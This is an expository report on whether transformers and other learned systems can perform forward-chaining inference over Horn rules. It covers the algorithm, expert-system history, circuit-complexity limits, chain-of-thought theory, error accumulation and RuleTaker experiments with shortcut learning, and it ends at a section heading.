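# Can machine learning systems learn to reason by forward chaining, and where does the reasoning break down?

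## What forward chaining is, and what would show that a system has learned it

Forward chaining is a method of logical inference that starts from a set of facts and if-then rules, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Programmers have built it into rule-based software since the 1970s, and conventional programs carry it out exactly and fast. More recently, researchers have asked whether a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, can learn to do the same. Their results are hard to interpret without a precise idea of the procedure, because a network can often answer a logic problem correctly without carrying out the inference steps that justify the answer.

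### The vocabulary and the algorithm

A *fact* is a statement that the problem gives as true, such as "A holds". A *rule* is an if-then statement with one or more premises and exactly one conclusion, such as "if A and B, then C", written A∧B→C. Logicians call such a rule a definite Horn clause. A *knowledge base* is an explicit collection of facts and rules, separate from the procedure that reasons over it. When someone asks whether a statement follows from the knowledge base, that statement is the *query*.

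The method needs only one kind of step, *modus ponens*. From "A" and "if A then C", conclude C; if a rule has several premises, all of them must already be in hand. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Propositional Definite Clauses*, build the whole procedure on that step. In pseudocode, with one pass of the loop for each round:

```
FORWARD-CHAIN(facts, rules, query)
    known ← facts
    repeat
        if query is in known: return "provable"
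        new ← conclusions, not yet in known, of all rules
              whose premises are all in known
        if new is empty: return "not provable"
        known ← known ∪ new
```

The textbook version of forward chaining adds one statement at a time. Adding a whole round of statements at once produces the same final set and gives a natural measure of difficulty. The *proof depth* of a query is the round in which forward chaining first derives that query.

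Take the facts A and B, the rules A∧B→C, A→E, C→D and D∧E→F, and the query F.

| Round | Rules that apply | Known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | A, B |
| 1 | A∧B→C, A→E | A, B, C, E |
| 2 | C→D | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | D∧E→F | A, B, C, D, E, F |

F appears in round 3, so its proof depth is 3, although the proof uses four rules. E is available after round 1, but F can't be derived until D is available too.

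Without the rule A→E, round 1 gives only C and round 2 gives D. In round 3, the only unused rule is D∧E→F, which cannot fire because it needs E and no rule concludes E. The procedure stops at {A, B, C, D}, the *closure* of this smaller knowledge base, and returns "not provable".

### What the procedure guarantees

Forward chaining is *sound*, meaning that everything it derives follows from the facts and rules. Suppose all the facts and rules are true, but forward chaining derives something false. The first false statement it derives must come from a rule whose premises were given or derived earlier, so those premises are true. But a rule with true premises and a false conclusion is itself false, which contradicts the assumption that all the rules are true.

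It is also *complete* for Horn rules, meaning that it derives everything that follows. The shortened example shows why. Let A, B, C and D be true and let E and F be false. Both facts hold, and so does every remaining rule (D∧E→F holds because E is false). The whole knowledge base can therefore be true while F is false, so F does not follow from it. Poole and Mackworth prove that the same construction works for any closure. If everything in the closure is true and everything else is false, every rule holds. Garg explains in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* why there is a single smallest set of this kind. If two assignments of true and false both satisfy the rules, then so does the assignment that makes true only what both make true.

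Completeness depends on the restriction to Horn rules. Given "A or B", A→C and B→C, the statement C follows, but forward chaining cannot derive it because neither A nor B is a fact on its own. The restriction to whole statements, without variables, also matters because, as Brachman and Levesque (2005) show in *Reasoning with Horn Clauses*, no procedure can settle every query once rules can apply to objects in general and build new objects out of old ones.

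A statement that is "not provable" from the knowledge base may still be true, as F may well be in the shortened example. A reasoner can show that F is provable by finding one derivation, but to show that it is not provable, it has to reach the closure and check that no rule adds anything, because any unexamined rule might be the one that leads to F. In a test, a reasoner that stops after two rounds and answers "not provable" if it hasn't derived F would get the original example wrong and the shortened one right by luck.

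Forward chaining still takes little computation. Each rule contributes a new conclusion at most once, so the number of useful steps cannot exceed the number of rules. The pseudocode above wastes effort by rereading every rule in every round. A better implementation counts the premises each rule is still missing, lowers the count when one becomes known, and adds the rule's conclusion to the known set when the count reaches zero. Each premise of each rule then takes one operation, so the running time on a sequential machine grows in proportion to the size of the knowledge base. Horn inference is also P-complete, so theorists doubt that parallel hardware can shorten it much in general.

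### Starting from the query instead

*Backward chaining* works in the opposite direction. To prove F, it looks for a rule that concludes F, finds D∧E→F, and takes D and E as new goals. Proving D requires C, which requires the facts A and B. Proving E requires only A. No goals remain, so F is provable. Without the rule A→E, the same search would prove D and then fail on E, because no rule concludes E. It would have failed immediately if it had tried E first, so Poole and Mackworth advise picking the goal most likely to fail.

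Backward chaining considers only rules that could lead to the goal. If the knowledge base held a thousand further rules about other matters, forward chaining would derive all their consequences on its way to F, while backward chaining would never use them. But a plain backward search can repeat itself. Given A→B and B→A, with neither A nor B a fact, a search for A goes to B, back to A, and so on forever, while forward chaining finds no rule to apply and stops. Brachman and Levesque give an example without a loop, a ladder of paired statements in which each statement follows from either of the two on the rung below. With no facts at the bottom, the backward search for a goal k rungs up fails only after about 2<sup>k</sup> steps, which is over a billion at k = 30. A search that remembers which goals it has already tried avoids both problems.

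Both procedures give the same verdict on F, so the answer alone cannot show which one a learned system used, or whether it used either.

### From the Advice Taker to R1

The idea of a program that reasons from statements it receives goes back to John McCarthy. He presented *Programs with Common Sense* at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. The paper proposes a program, the Advice Taker, that would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises in a formal language. Its users would improve it by telling it things, and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy's long-term aim was a machine that learns from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program had to be able to be told something before it could learn it.

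Working systems of this kind came two decades later. At Carnegie Mellon University, Charles Forgy developed OPS5, a programming language in which a forward-chaining engine matches rules against a working memory and carries out the actions of those that match. Because those actions can delete facts as well as add them, the guarantees above do not hold for OPS5 programs in general. The best-known OPS5 program was R1, later XCON, an *expert system*, which McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined as a program meant to embody the knowledge and ability of an expert. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, described how it took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer and produced diagrams of the complete machine, building up a single acceptable configuration by matching rules instead of trying out several. A typical computer system had about 90 components, and the manufacturer,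 Digital Equipment Corporation, used the program regularly from January 1980, according to McDermott, in *The Formative Years*. The university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, but that keeping it in operation took expensive rewriting. People had to write every rule, and the engine could use only knowledge that someone had put into that form. The work of writing and rewriting rules made learning attractive. A system that learned from examples might take its facts and rules in ordinary English, and RuleTaker, a 2020 experiment, tested that possibility.

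### Language models and their written steps

The learned systems in this report are mostly language models. A *language model* is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called *weights*, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

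Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as a stack of self-attention and feed-forward layers. Each *layer* is a stage of processing that takes a list of numbers for each token in the text and passes on an updated list. Self-attention lets the update for one token draw on earlier tokens, so a "D" among the premises of a rule can pick up information from the place where the text stated D. The feed-forward part then updates each token's list separately. The designers fix the number of layers before training, so the model uses the same number for an easy question as for a hard one.

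When a model gives a *direct answer*, it outputs "provable" or "not provable" with no written steps in between, so it has to combine the facts and rules within its fixed stack of layers, whether the proof depth is 3 or 30. With a *chain of thought*, the model first writes intermediate steps, such as "A and B give C" and then "C gives D". Every token it writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next run. This text can serve as the variable `known` in the pseudocode, and it can be longer for a deeper proof. According to Floridi and colleagues, researchers found in 2022 that simply telling a model to think step by step often produces such text and raises accuracy on problems with several steps.

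A *reasoning model* is a language model that further training has taught to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as the first. In their account, the model first learns to imitate worked solutions, then goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score can come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from a program that checks the work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called training on automatically checkable problems the new major stage of 2025, and said that models trained this way develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans". Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), who studied one such model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at length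 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, see a fundamental shift in how language models approach problems. If the checking program tests only the final answer, a faulty derivation that reaches the correct verdict earns the same score as a sound proof.

### Three tests

If a model correctly answers that F is provable in the worked example, and that F is not provable in the version without A→E, what has it learned?

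The *right answer* test checks only the verdicts and counts how many are correct over many problems. It is easy to run and objective, and most headline accuracy figures report its results. But one of these two problems has four rules and the other has three, so a model that output "provable" whenever a problem had four rules would also have got both right. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data without the inference that makes the answer right, is called a *shortcut*. The shortcut keeps working as long as the test problems come from the same generator as the training problems, so a high score on them does not show whether the model is using the shortcut or logic.

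To test for the *right procedure*, experimenters change the problems in ways that make no difference to forward chaining. The algorithm gives the same result if C becomes Q throughout, if the rules come in another order, or if someone adds rules about unrelated letters. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, offers a way to put a number on this. Write κ(·|x) for the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token after the text x, and let t be any change that preserves the logic of x. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such t,

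V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε,

where V measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and ε is small. (If the change renames the query itself, the answer has to change its name too before the comparison makes sense.) A companion condition covers the rules of inference: whenever y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an exact forward chainer that prints the next conclusion in a fixed order, ε and δ are both zero. The counter of rules fails as soon as someone adds an irrelevant fifth one.

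Renaming and reordering are mild changes, and a model may have seen plenty of both in training. An *out-of-distribution test* uses problems generated differently from the training problems, such as ones with deeper proofs or a different mix of rules, that can still be solved by the same modus ponens. A model that passes might still be chaining backward, or using some other method that is equivalent over the range tested. A model that fails on proofs of depth 30 may have learned no procedure, may have learned the right one but run out of layers, or may have a small chance of error at each step that adds up. At 99% reliability per step, thirty steps in a row succeed only about 74% of the time. The pattern of errors is often more informative than the average score. A model that has the right procedure but sometimes slips gets steadily worse with depth, while one that relies on a shortcut can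 fail badly even on a shallow problem if the misleading feature is present.

The *right stated reason* test applies when the model writes out its steps. A model could choose "provable" because it counted four rules, then write a valid derivation of F from A and B. Checking the derivation line by line would not show whether it had produced the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Stated reasoning can also be invalid and still help produce the answer. Højer cites work from 2025 in which chains of thought with invalid content still improved performance on some tasks.

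### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

Some authors think that no score on such tests could show that a language model reasons. Højer argues that language models do not fit the usual definitions of reasoning, which describe it as thinking about something logically and systematically. A model with a limited context window is mathematically a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state, here the text in the window. Training makes the model's probabilities match those in the data. The training objective does not enforce logical consistency, so any consistency that appears is a regularity learned from the data and is not guaranteed. He proposes the term "inference" instead, in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, which differs from logical inference such as modus ponens.

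Floridi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They mainly study abduction, the step from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, but they claim more broadly that a language model "does not follow the rules of inference or logic". They argue that an instruction to think step by step makes the model imitate how people write out their reasoning, which is associated with correct solutions in the training data. They extend this argument to reasoning models, whose hidden steps are still tokens produced one after another. Their evidence on logic is weaker than their claim. It includes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate reasoning models, often accepted fallacious arguments, and reports that models fail when a familiar puzzle changes slightly.

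Kempt and Lavie, by contrast, argue that the word "reasoning" can apply to language models. They are responding to the description of these models as "stochastic parrots", which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, and do not answer Højer or Floridi by name. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be purely behavioural. On this view, a system that imitates thinking a problem through, uses its own text as a scaffold and corrects itself along the way is reasoning, whether or not it understands. They add that people also apply many heuristics without understanding the principles behind them. However, they concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that a system working only from probabilities cannot deduce in the strict sense. Since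 forward chaining is purely deductive, this last concession brings them closer to their opponents on forward chaining than their paper's title suggests.

Part of the disagreement is about whether "reasoning" names a kind of behaviour or a kind of process, which no experiment will settle. Whether models can carry out a logical procedure is a separate question, and the argument from Markov chains does not show that they cannot. A conventional program that reads a knowledge base of limited size and prints each new conclusion in turn performs forward chaining perfectly. It also fits Højer's description, because it maps the text so far to a next symbol with probability 1. The program differs from a trained network in the size of ε and δ and in the range of problems over which they stay small. Højer would not count small values as evidence of reasoning, since to him they show only that the model's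 probabilities are stable. An engineer deciding whether to trust a model with a chain of thirty rules would still want to know them.

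## What theory says a fixed-depth network can and cannot compute

A transformer with hand-set weights can run forward chaining, one round per layer. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) set the weights this way for BERT, an early transformer in which every position can draw on the whole input, and the network solved every problem up to depth 10. More layers would extend that range, but there are strong reasons to think that no fixed number of layers is enough for every knowledge base.

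### One round per layer

The problems consist of facts such as "Alice is happy", rules with one to three premises, and a query. Layer 1 turns each rule into a list of numbers divided into four slots, three for the premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds 63 numbers that identify a statement and one number for its status, which is 1 if the network has proved the statement and 0 if it has not. A rule with fewer than three premises gets dummy premises that always count as true, and a fact becomes a rule whose premises are all dummies. The query F becomes the rule F→F, stored at the first position in the text, where the network later reads its answer.

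Each later layer carries out one round in two stages. First, attention compares every premise slot with every conclusion slot and gives each pair a score. For a large constant β, the score is at most ¾β if the two slots hold different statements, at least β if they hold the same statement, and about 1¼β if the network has also proved that statement. Attention turns scores into weights exponentially, so almost all the weight goes to the best match. A premise D therefore receives a value between 0.8 and 1 if any rule has already proved D, and between 0 and 0.2 if none has.

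The feed-forward part then adds up the three premise values of each rule. If the total is s, it sets the status of the conclusion to

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three premises hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives exactly 1; if any premise fails, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. This step also removes the small inaccuracies that attention introduced, so they don't build up from layer to layer.

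The worked example, with facts A and B and query F, goes through the network like this:

| Layer | Step | Marked as proved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parse the text | A, B |
| 2 | A∧B→C and A→E apply | A, B, C, E |
| 3 | C→D applies | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | D∧E→F applies | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 5 | F→F brings the result to the first position | answer: provable |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a BERT with n layers has a setting of its weights that solves every problem in their collection needing at most n − 2 rounds. The example needs three rounds, so five layers are enough. Without the rule A→E, F would never get the status 1, and the network would correctly answer "not provable". The same five-layer network would wrongly give that answer for a provable query of depth 4, because it would run out of layers. The only error a network built this way can make is to reject a provable query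 whose proof is too deep.

### Why more layers are always needed somewhere

The theoretical limit comes from comparing two classes of problems. The first, P, contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary sequential program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Horn inference is in P because its counting algorithm runs in linear time. It is also P-complete, which means a simple translation turns any problem in P into a question about facts and Horn rules.

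Logic circuits show how such a translation can work. Each wire in the circuit gets a letter, and the letters of input wires that are on become facts. An AND gate with inputs A and B and output C becomes the rule A∧B→C, and an OR gate becomes the two rules A→C and B→C. (NOT gates need a second letter for each wire, meaning "this wire is off".) Forward chaining then computes the circuit's output, and a circuit with a long path of gates becomes a knowledge base with a deep proof. A fast parallel method for Horn inference would therefore give a fast parallel method for evaluating any circuit, and so for solving every problem in P.

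The second class, TC⁰, contains problems that very shallow circuits can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines it using circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, most of which can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some constant depth solve it for every input length n, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of n. Theorists usually also require uniformity, meaning that one small program can generate the circuits for all lengths.

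Transformers fit this description because they do so much in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied log-precision transformers, whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. That is enough bits to point to any position in the text but far too few to store the whole text in one number. They proved that uniform TC⁰ circuits can compute everything such a network computes when it answers directly. Roughly, a few levels of majority gates can do the averaging in one layer, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed circuit depth.

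If TC⁰ and P are different classes, no fixed-depth log-precision transformer answers every Horn query correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly name one form of this problem, Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of Horn clauses can all be true together. (F is provable exactly when adding "F is false" makes that impossible.) Theorists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved that the classes differ, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. The same gap in the proofs affects a close relative of chaining, the spread of prerequisites through a hierarchy of concepts. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) separates what is proved about that problem from what remains open for general TC⁰ circuits.

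The result is limited in practice because it concerns only perfect accuracy on arbitrarily large inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small inputs. The result also doesn't predict the depth at which a particular network will start to fail, or how many problems it will get wrong. If a 100-layer model fails a depth-5 query, the cause is something else, such as weights that don't implement the procedure.

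### One premise or several

The number of premises in a rule strongly affects how much of the work can be done in parallel. If every rule has just one premise, the knowledge base is a directed graph with edges from premises to conclusions, and answering a query means checking whether a path leads to it from any fact. This problem is called *graph reachability*.

Suppose P₀ is a fact and eight rules form a chain, P₀→P₁, P₁→P₂, and so on up to P₇→P₈. Plain forward chaining takes eight rounds to reach P₈. *Path doubling* instead combines rules with each other. The first round combines each neighbouring pair, so that P₀→P₁ and P₁→P₂ give P₀→P₂. The second round combines these two-link rules into four-link rules such as P₀→P₄ and P₄→P₈, and the third produces P₀→P₈. Applying that rule to the fact P₀ then proves P₈. The number of doubling rounds is about log₂ of the number of links, so a chain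 of 1,000 links takes ten.

Path doubling does not remove the limit on fixed-depth networks, because the number of steps it needs still grows with log₂ of the proof depth. It also has to store the joined rules, and when the rules branch heavily there can be one for nearly every pair of statements. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, note that reachability in directed graphs is complete for NL, a class inside P, so a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve reachability in general either unless NL equals TC⁰.

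Rules with several premises are harder to join because the number of joined rules can grow very quickly. In the worked example, joining D∧E→F with C→D and A→E gives just one rule, A∧C→F. But suppose there are twenty statements X₁ to X₂₀, where each Xᵢ follows from either Uᵢ or Vᵢ, and a final rule needs all twenty to conclude Q. Joining these 41 rules produces a separate rule for Q for every way of choosing U or V twenty times, which is more than a million rules. Forward chaining would answer the same query in two rounds, because it only has to record which of the Xᵢ hold.

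Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, call this joining of rules *rule synthesis*. They observe that the number of redundant joined rules can grow exponentially when rules have several premises, and that finding the most efficient order in which to join them is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Fast parallel algorithms exist for some restricted kinds of multi-premise knowledge base, but one that works for all kinds is unlikely to exist because Horn inference is P-complete.

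### Must layers grow in step with depth?

In an appendix, Vompa and Tammet argue for a more specific limit than the complexity results give. They claim that the number of layers a model needs grows at least in proportion to the depth of the proof, and that a model with L layers cannot consistently solve problems deeper than L. They assume that attention performs only one sequential retrieval step per layer. For instance, given the fact A and the rules A→B and A∧B→C, the first layer can apply only A→B, because B is not yet available for the other rule. The second layer can then use B to derive C.

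This assumption is not enough to support the conclusion. Path doubling also makes one retrieval per layer, and according to the same appendix it solves single-premise chains in a logarithmic number of layers. The exception extends to rules with several premises. In the worked example, the first reasoning layer could derive C and E in the usual way and also build the joined rule A∧C→F, by having the slot for D retrieve C→D and the slot for E retrieve A→E. The second layer could then derive F from A and C. Each slot would make one retrieval per layer, and a query of proof depth 3 would take two reasoning layers instead of three.

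The linear claim therefore needs a second assumption, that layers pass on only facts and never joined rules. This is true almost by definition for a network that does plain forward chaining. For transformers in general, it's a reasonable conjecture about hard multi-premise problems, and Vompa and Tammet themselves describe the scaling as hypothetical. The complexity results support only weaker lower bounds, well short of linear growth. If TC⁰ differs from P, the number of layers can't stay constant. If P-complete problems have no fast parallel algorithms, it also can't grow as slowly as log n or a fixed power of log n, at least in a network of reasonable width. The construction for BERT shows that a linear number of layers is enough, but the models Vompa and Tammet trained needed far more, which they consider an open puzzle.

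### What written steps add

A chain of thought gets around the limit because the fixed number of layers applies only to a single run of the network, and the model runs again for every token it writes, using the results of earlier runs. In the worked example, a model could write just "C, E, D, F". At each step, it would have to find one rule whose premises are all in the text and whose conclusion is not, which takes no more layers for the last step of a long proof than for the first. The amount of writing depends on how many conclusions the model derives, not on how many rounds they take, so a shallow problem with a thousand irrelevant rules could need a very long chain of thought if the model wrote down every conclusion that followed.

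Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can solve. Since gates translate into Horn rules, writing one gate value at a time closely resembles forward chaining by writing one conclusion at a time. In their experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on evaluating circuits and other tasks that are hard to parallelise, especially for networks with few layers.

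How many steps are enough? Merrill and Sabharwal answered this by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a sequential computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Let TIME(t) be the problems a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems a transformer solves with about t written tokens. They proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t),

so t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of the machine. Each token records what the machine did in one step, including the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To find out what is on the tape now, the network adds up the past moves to get the current position, then looks up the most recent symbol written there.

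Allowing on the order of log n steps adds very little. For a problem of 1,000 tokens that would be about ten steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. With steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, which it can't do when answering directly if the usual conjectures hold. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including Horn satisfiability. The proofs of what transformers can do assume idealised attention and slightly generalised normalisation between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for polynomially many steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

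In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that raising the budget of written steps from r(n) to r(n)<sup>1+ε</sup> lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. This holds for any r(n) of at least n and any ε above zero, however small. Unlike the limit on direct answers, this result does not rest on an unproved conjecture. It matters less for Horn inference, which needs only a modest budget.

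On two basic mathematical tasks, ordinary written reasoning can do the same job as the strange-looking records of a Turing machine. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers of constant size can solve both tasks by writing out derivations in a common mathematical format.

### Having the weights and finding them

All of these positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their theorem and study learning separately. When they trained the same kind of network on examples, it scored almost perfectly on problems from the generator that produced those examples and much worse on problems from another, although the hand-set weights would have solved both.

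Training normally uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Nothing in this procedure favors forward chaining over any other method that gives the same answers on those examples. Gradient descent also works best when a small improvement in the weights brings a small improvement in the score. The construction for BERT is badly suited to this because its parts are of little use separately. A network that performs the first two rounds correctly but not the third may do no better than guessing on depth-3 queries. But counting the rules in the problem can raise the score from the start of training.

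If the training data contain written steps, the network only has to learn to apply one rule at a time, and it gets a correction for every inference. Vompa and Tammet summarise earlier theory as showing that gradient descent needs exponentially many iterations to learn some serial computations from direct answers, but can learn them efficiently with a chain of thought. These results concern particular families of problems, and Vompa and Tammet report that training on a combination of direct and chain-of-thought answers made direct answers learnable in their own experiments.

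A network too shallow to represent the full procedure may still score well on a test with few deep problems, so a high score does not show that the network can represent the procedure. Randomly generated rules tend to produce such tests because long paths are exponentially rarer than short ones.

### How errors add up over a long chain

Even a model that has learned the right step will sometimes apply it incorrectly. If each step is correct with probability p, the errors are independent, and the model never corrects one, a chain of k steps is entirely correct with probability p<sup>k</sup>.

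| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless chain falls to one half after about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows chains about ten times as long at the same overall reliability. Both assumptions behind this arithmetic can fail, so it doesn't prove that language models can't reason over long chains, as people sometimes argue.

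Errors may cluster in certain problems. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of problems but is only 90% accurate per step on the rest, perhaps because those contain confusingly similar names. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it gets about 90% of 100-step chains completely right. A model with a 1% chance of error at every step, independent of the other steps, has the same average but gets only about 37% of those chains right. Average accuracy per step therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two models.

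Dependence between steps can also make long chains less reliable. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a false conclusion can cause errors at every later step. The text also gets longer as the chain grows, which may make the right premises harder to find. If the error rate rose steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, only about 13% of chains would be free of errors.

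Correction matters just as much. If a model repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. Forward chaining makes some mistakes easy to repair. The model can still apply a rule it overlooked, since the premises remain in the text, and a mistake about a statement that the proof doesn't use doesn't affect the answer. Deriving a false statement is more serious, because ordinary forward chaining never removes statements. The model would have to recognise that the statement doesn't follow and stop using it.

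A flawed chain can also reach the right answer. If half of the flawed chains did so on a test with two possible answers, a model with 37% flawless chains would still score about 68%.

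## Training on facts and rules in the prompt: high scores and the shortcuts behind them

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) made the first systematic attempt to train a transformer to chain rules written in English. They trained a network called RuleTaker on computer-generated problems, and it answered 99% of new ones correctly. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on what such scores mean by showing that a BERT model trained on problems from one generator failed on problems from another.

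### RuleTaker

A program generated every training problem, starting with a random knowledge base of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Each knowledge base was either about people and their attributes ("Bob is big") or about animals and what they do to each other ("The cat chases the dog"). A rule about "someone" applied to every name in the problem, so with four people it stood for four rules, one for each person. A conventional reasoner derived the closure round by round. The program then chose queries from inside and outside the closure, added "not" to some so that "true" and "false" were equally common answers, and used a few sentence templates to turn everything into English. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true at depth 2.

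The network was RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on a large body of English text. It took the facts, rules and query together as input and directly answered true or false. Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum query depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and trained a separate model on each. No knowledge base appeared in both training and test.

Half of the problems came from knowledge bases that allow "not", which goes beyond Horn rules. RuleTaker handles it with a *closed-world assumption*: any statement that the reasoner can't prove counts as false. The rule "If a circuit does not have a switch then the circuit is complete" therefore applies unless the reasoner can prove that there is a switch. Adding a fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, so the reasoner has to determine whether there is a switch before it uses the rule. The generator was meant to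 discard knowledge bases in which a statement depends on its own absence, but Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, found that a bug had let a few through, and regenerated the data. The assumption also clashes with ordinary English. If the knowledge base contains only the rule that a car without gas doesn't work, the correct answer in RuleTaker is that the car doesn't work, because nothing proves that it has gas.

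### Chains deeper than the training data

Every model scored at least 99% on new questions of the kind it had trained on. At depth 5, a model trained on queries up to depth 3 still got 97.6% right, but one trained only up to depth 2 got 37.2%, well below chance.

These scores are hard to interpret because depth and provability were correlated in the test data. Clark and colleagues measured the depth of a query without a proof by how far a backward search gets before it fails, and in random knowledge bases such searches usually fail early. In *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language*, Picco, Hoang and colleagues (2021) counted the queries without a proof at each depth. The table shows their counts beside RuleTaker's accuracy.

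| Depth of query | Queries without a proof | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 43.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

Suppose a model chained backward correctly for three steps and, if the query was still unsettled, answered that a proof exists. It would score about 90.7% at depth 4 and 96.6% at depth 5 without ever completing a fourth step. The model trained to depth 3 scored clearly higher than that at depth 4, but only one point higher at depth 5. The model trained to depth 2 may have answered that no proof exists in such cases, which would explain a score below 50%. The model trained only on depth 0 certainly did something similar. According to Clark and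 colleagues, it learned to label every statement false unless the text gave it as a fact, and it was right 11.2% of the time at depth 5.

### Deleted sentences, hand-written rules and paraphrases

If every proof of a query uses a certain sentence, deleting that sentence will always change the answer forward chaining gives. Clark and colleagues tested a model on this by taking provable queries from the problems without "not" and deleting one sentence at a time. Before the deletions, the model's accuracy on the same set of problems was 99.4%. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its correct answer more than 99% of the time. When the sentence was necessary, the model changed its answer only 81% of the time, and in the other 19% of cases it still called the query true although the text no longer supported it.

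They also tested the models on a well-known logic puzzle about birds and four sets of rules about electrical circuits, all written by hand. The models solved the bird puzzle almost perfectly. On the most complex circuit rules, the model trained to the greatest depth scored only 76.7%, while the one trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Most errors came from one kind of false query, in which the statement matches the conclusion of a rule whose conditions don't hold. The generator had rarely produced such examples, so deeper training didn't help.

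In another test, crowdworkers rewrote the facts and rules in their own words, so that "Bob is cold" might become a sentence about Bob crying in the snow. The best existing model scored 66.6% on these problems overall and 25.4% at depth 4. A model that also trained on paraphrases scored 98.8%, even though the test used different rewordings. Some of the first model's errors probably came from failing to recognise reworded facts rather than failing to chain them. The answer key also accepts some loose paraphrases, such as "Charlie has green teeth" for "Charlie is green".

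Knowledge of English also helped the network learn the logic. When Clark and colleagues consistently replaced each word with a random one and trained the network again, it scored 83.3% instead of 99.3%, although the logic of the problems was the same. To check for easy giveaways, they trained a much simpler network that mainly compares words, and it scored below 70% on every dataset that required inference. This rules out a single crude giveaway, but not weaker ones that a transformer could combine. They claimed only that transformers can emulate the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and left open whether this is reasoning.

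### Whole proofs or one step at a time

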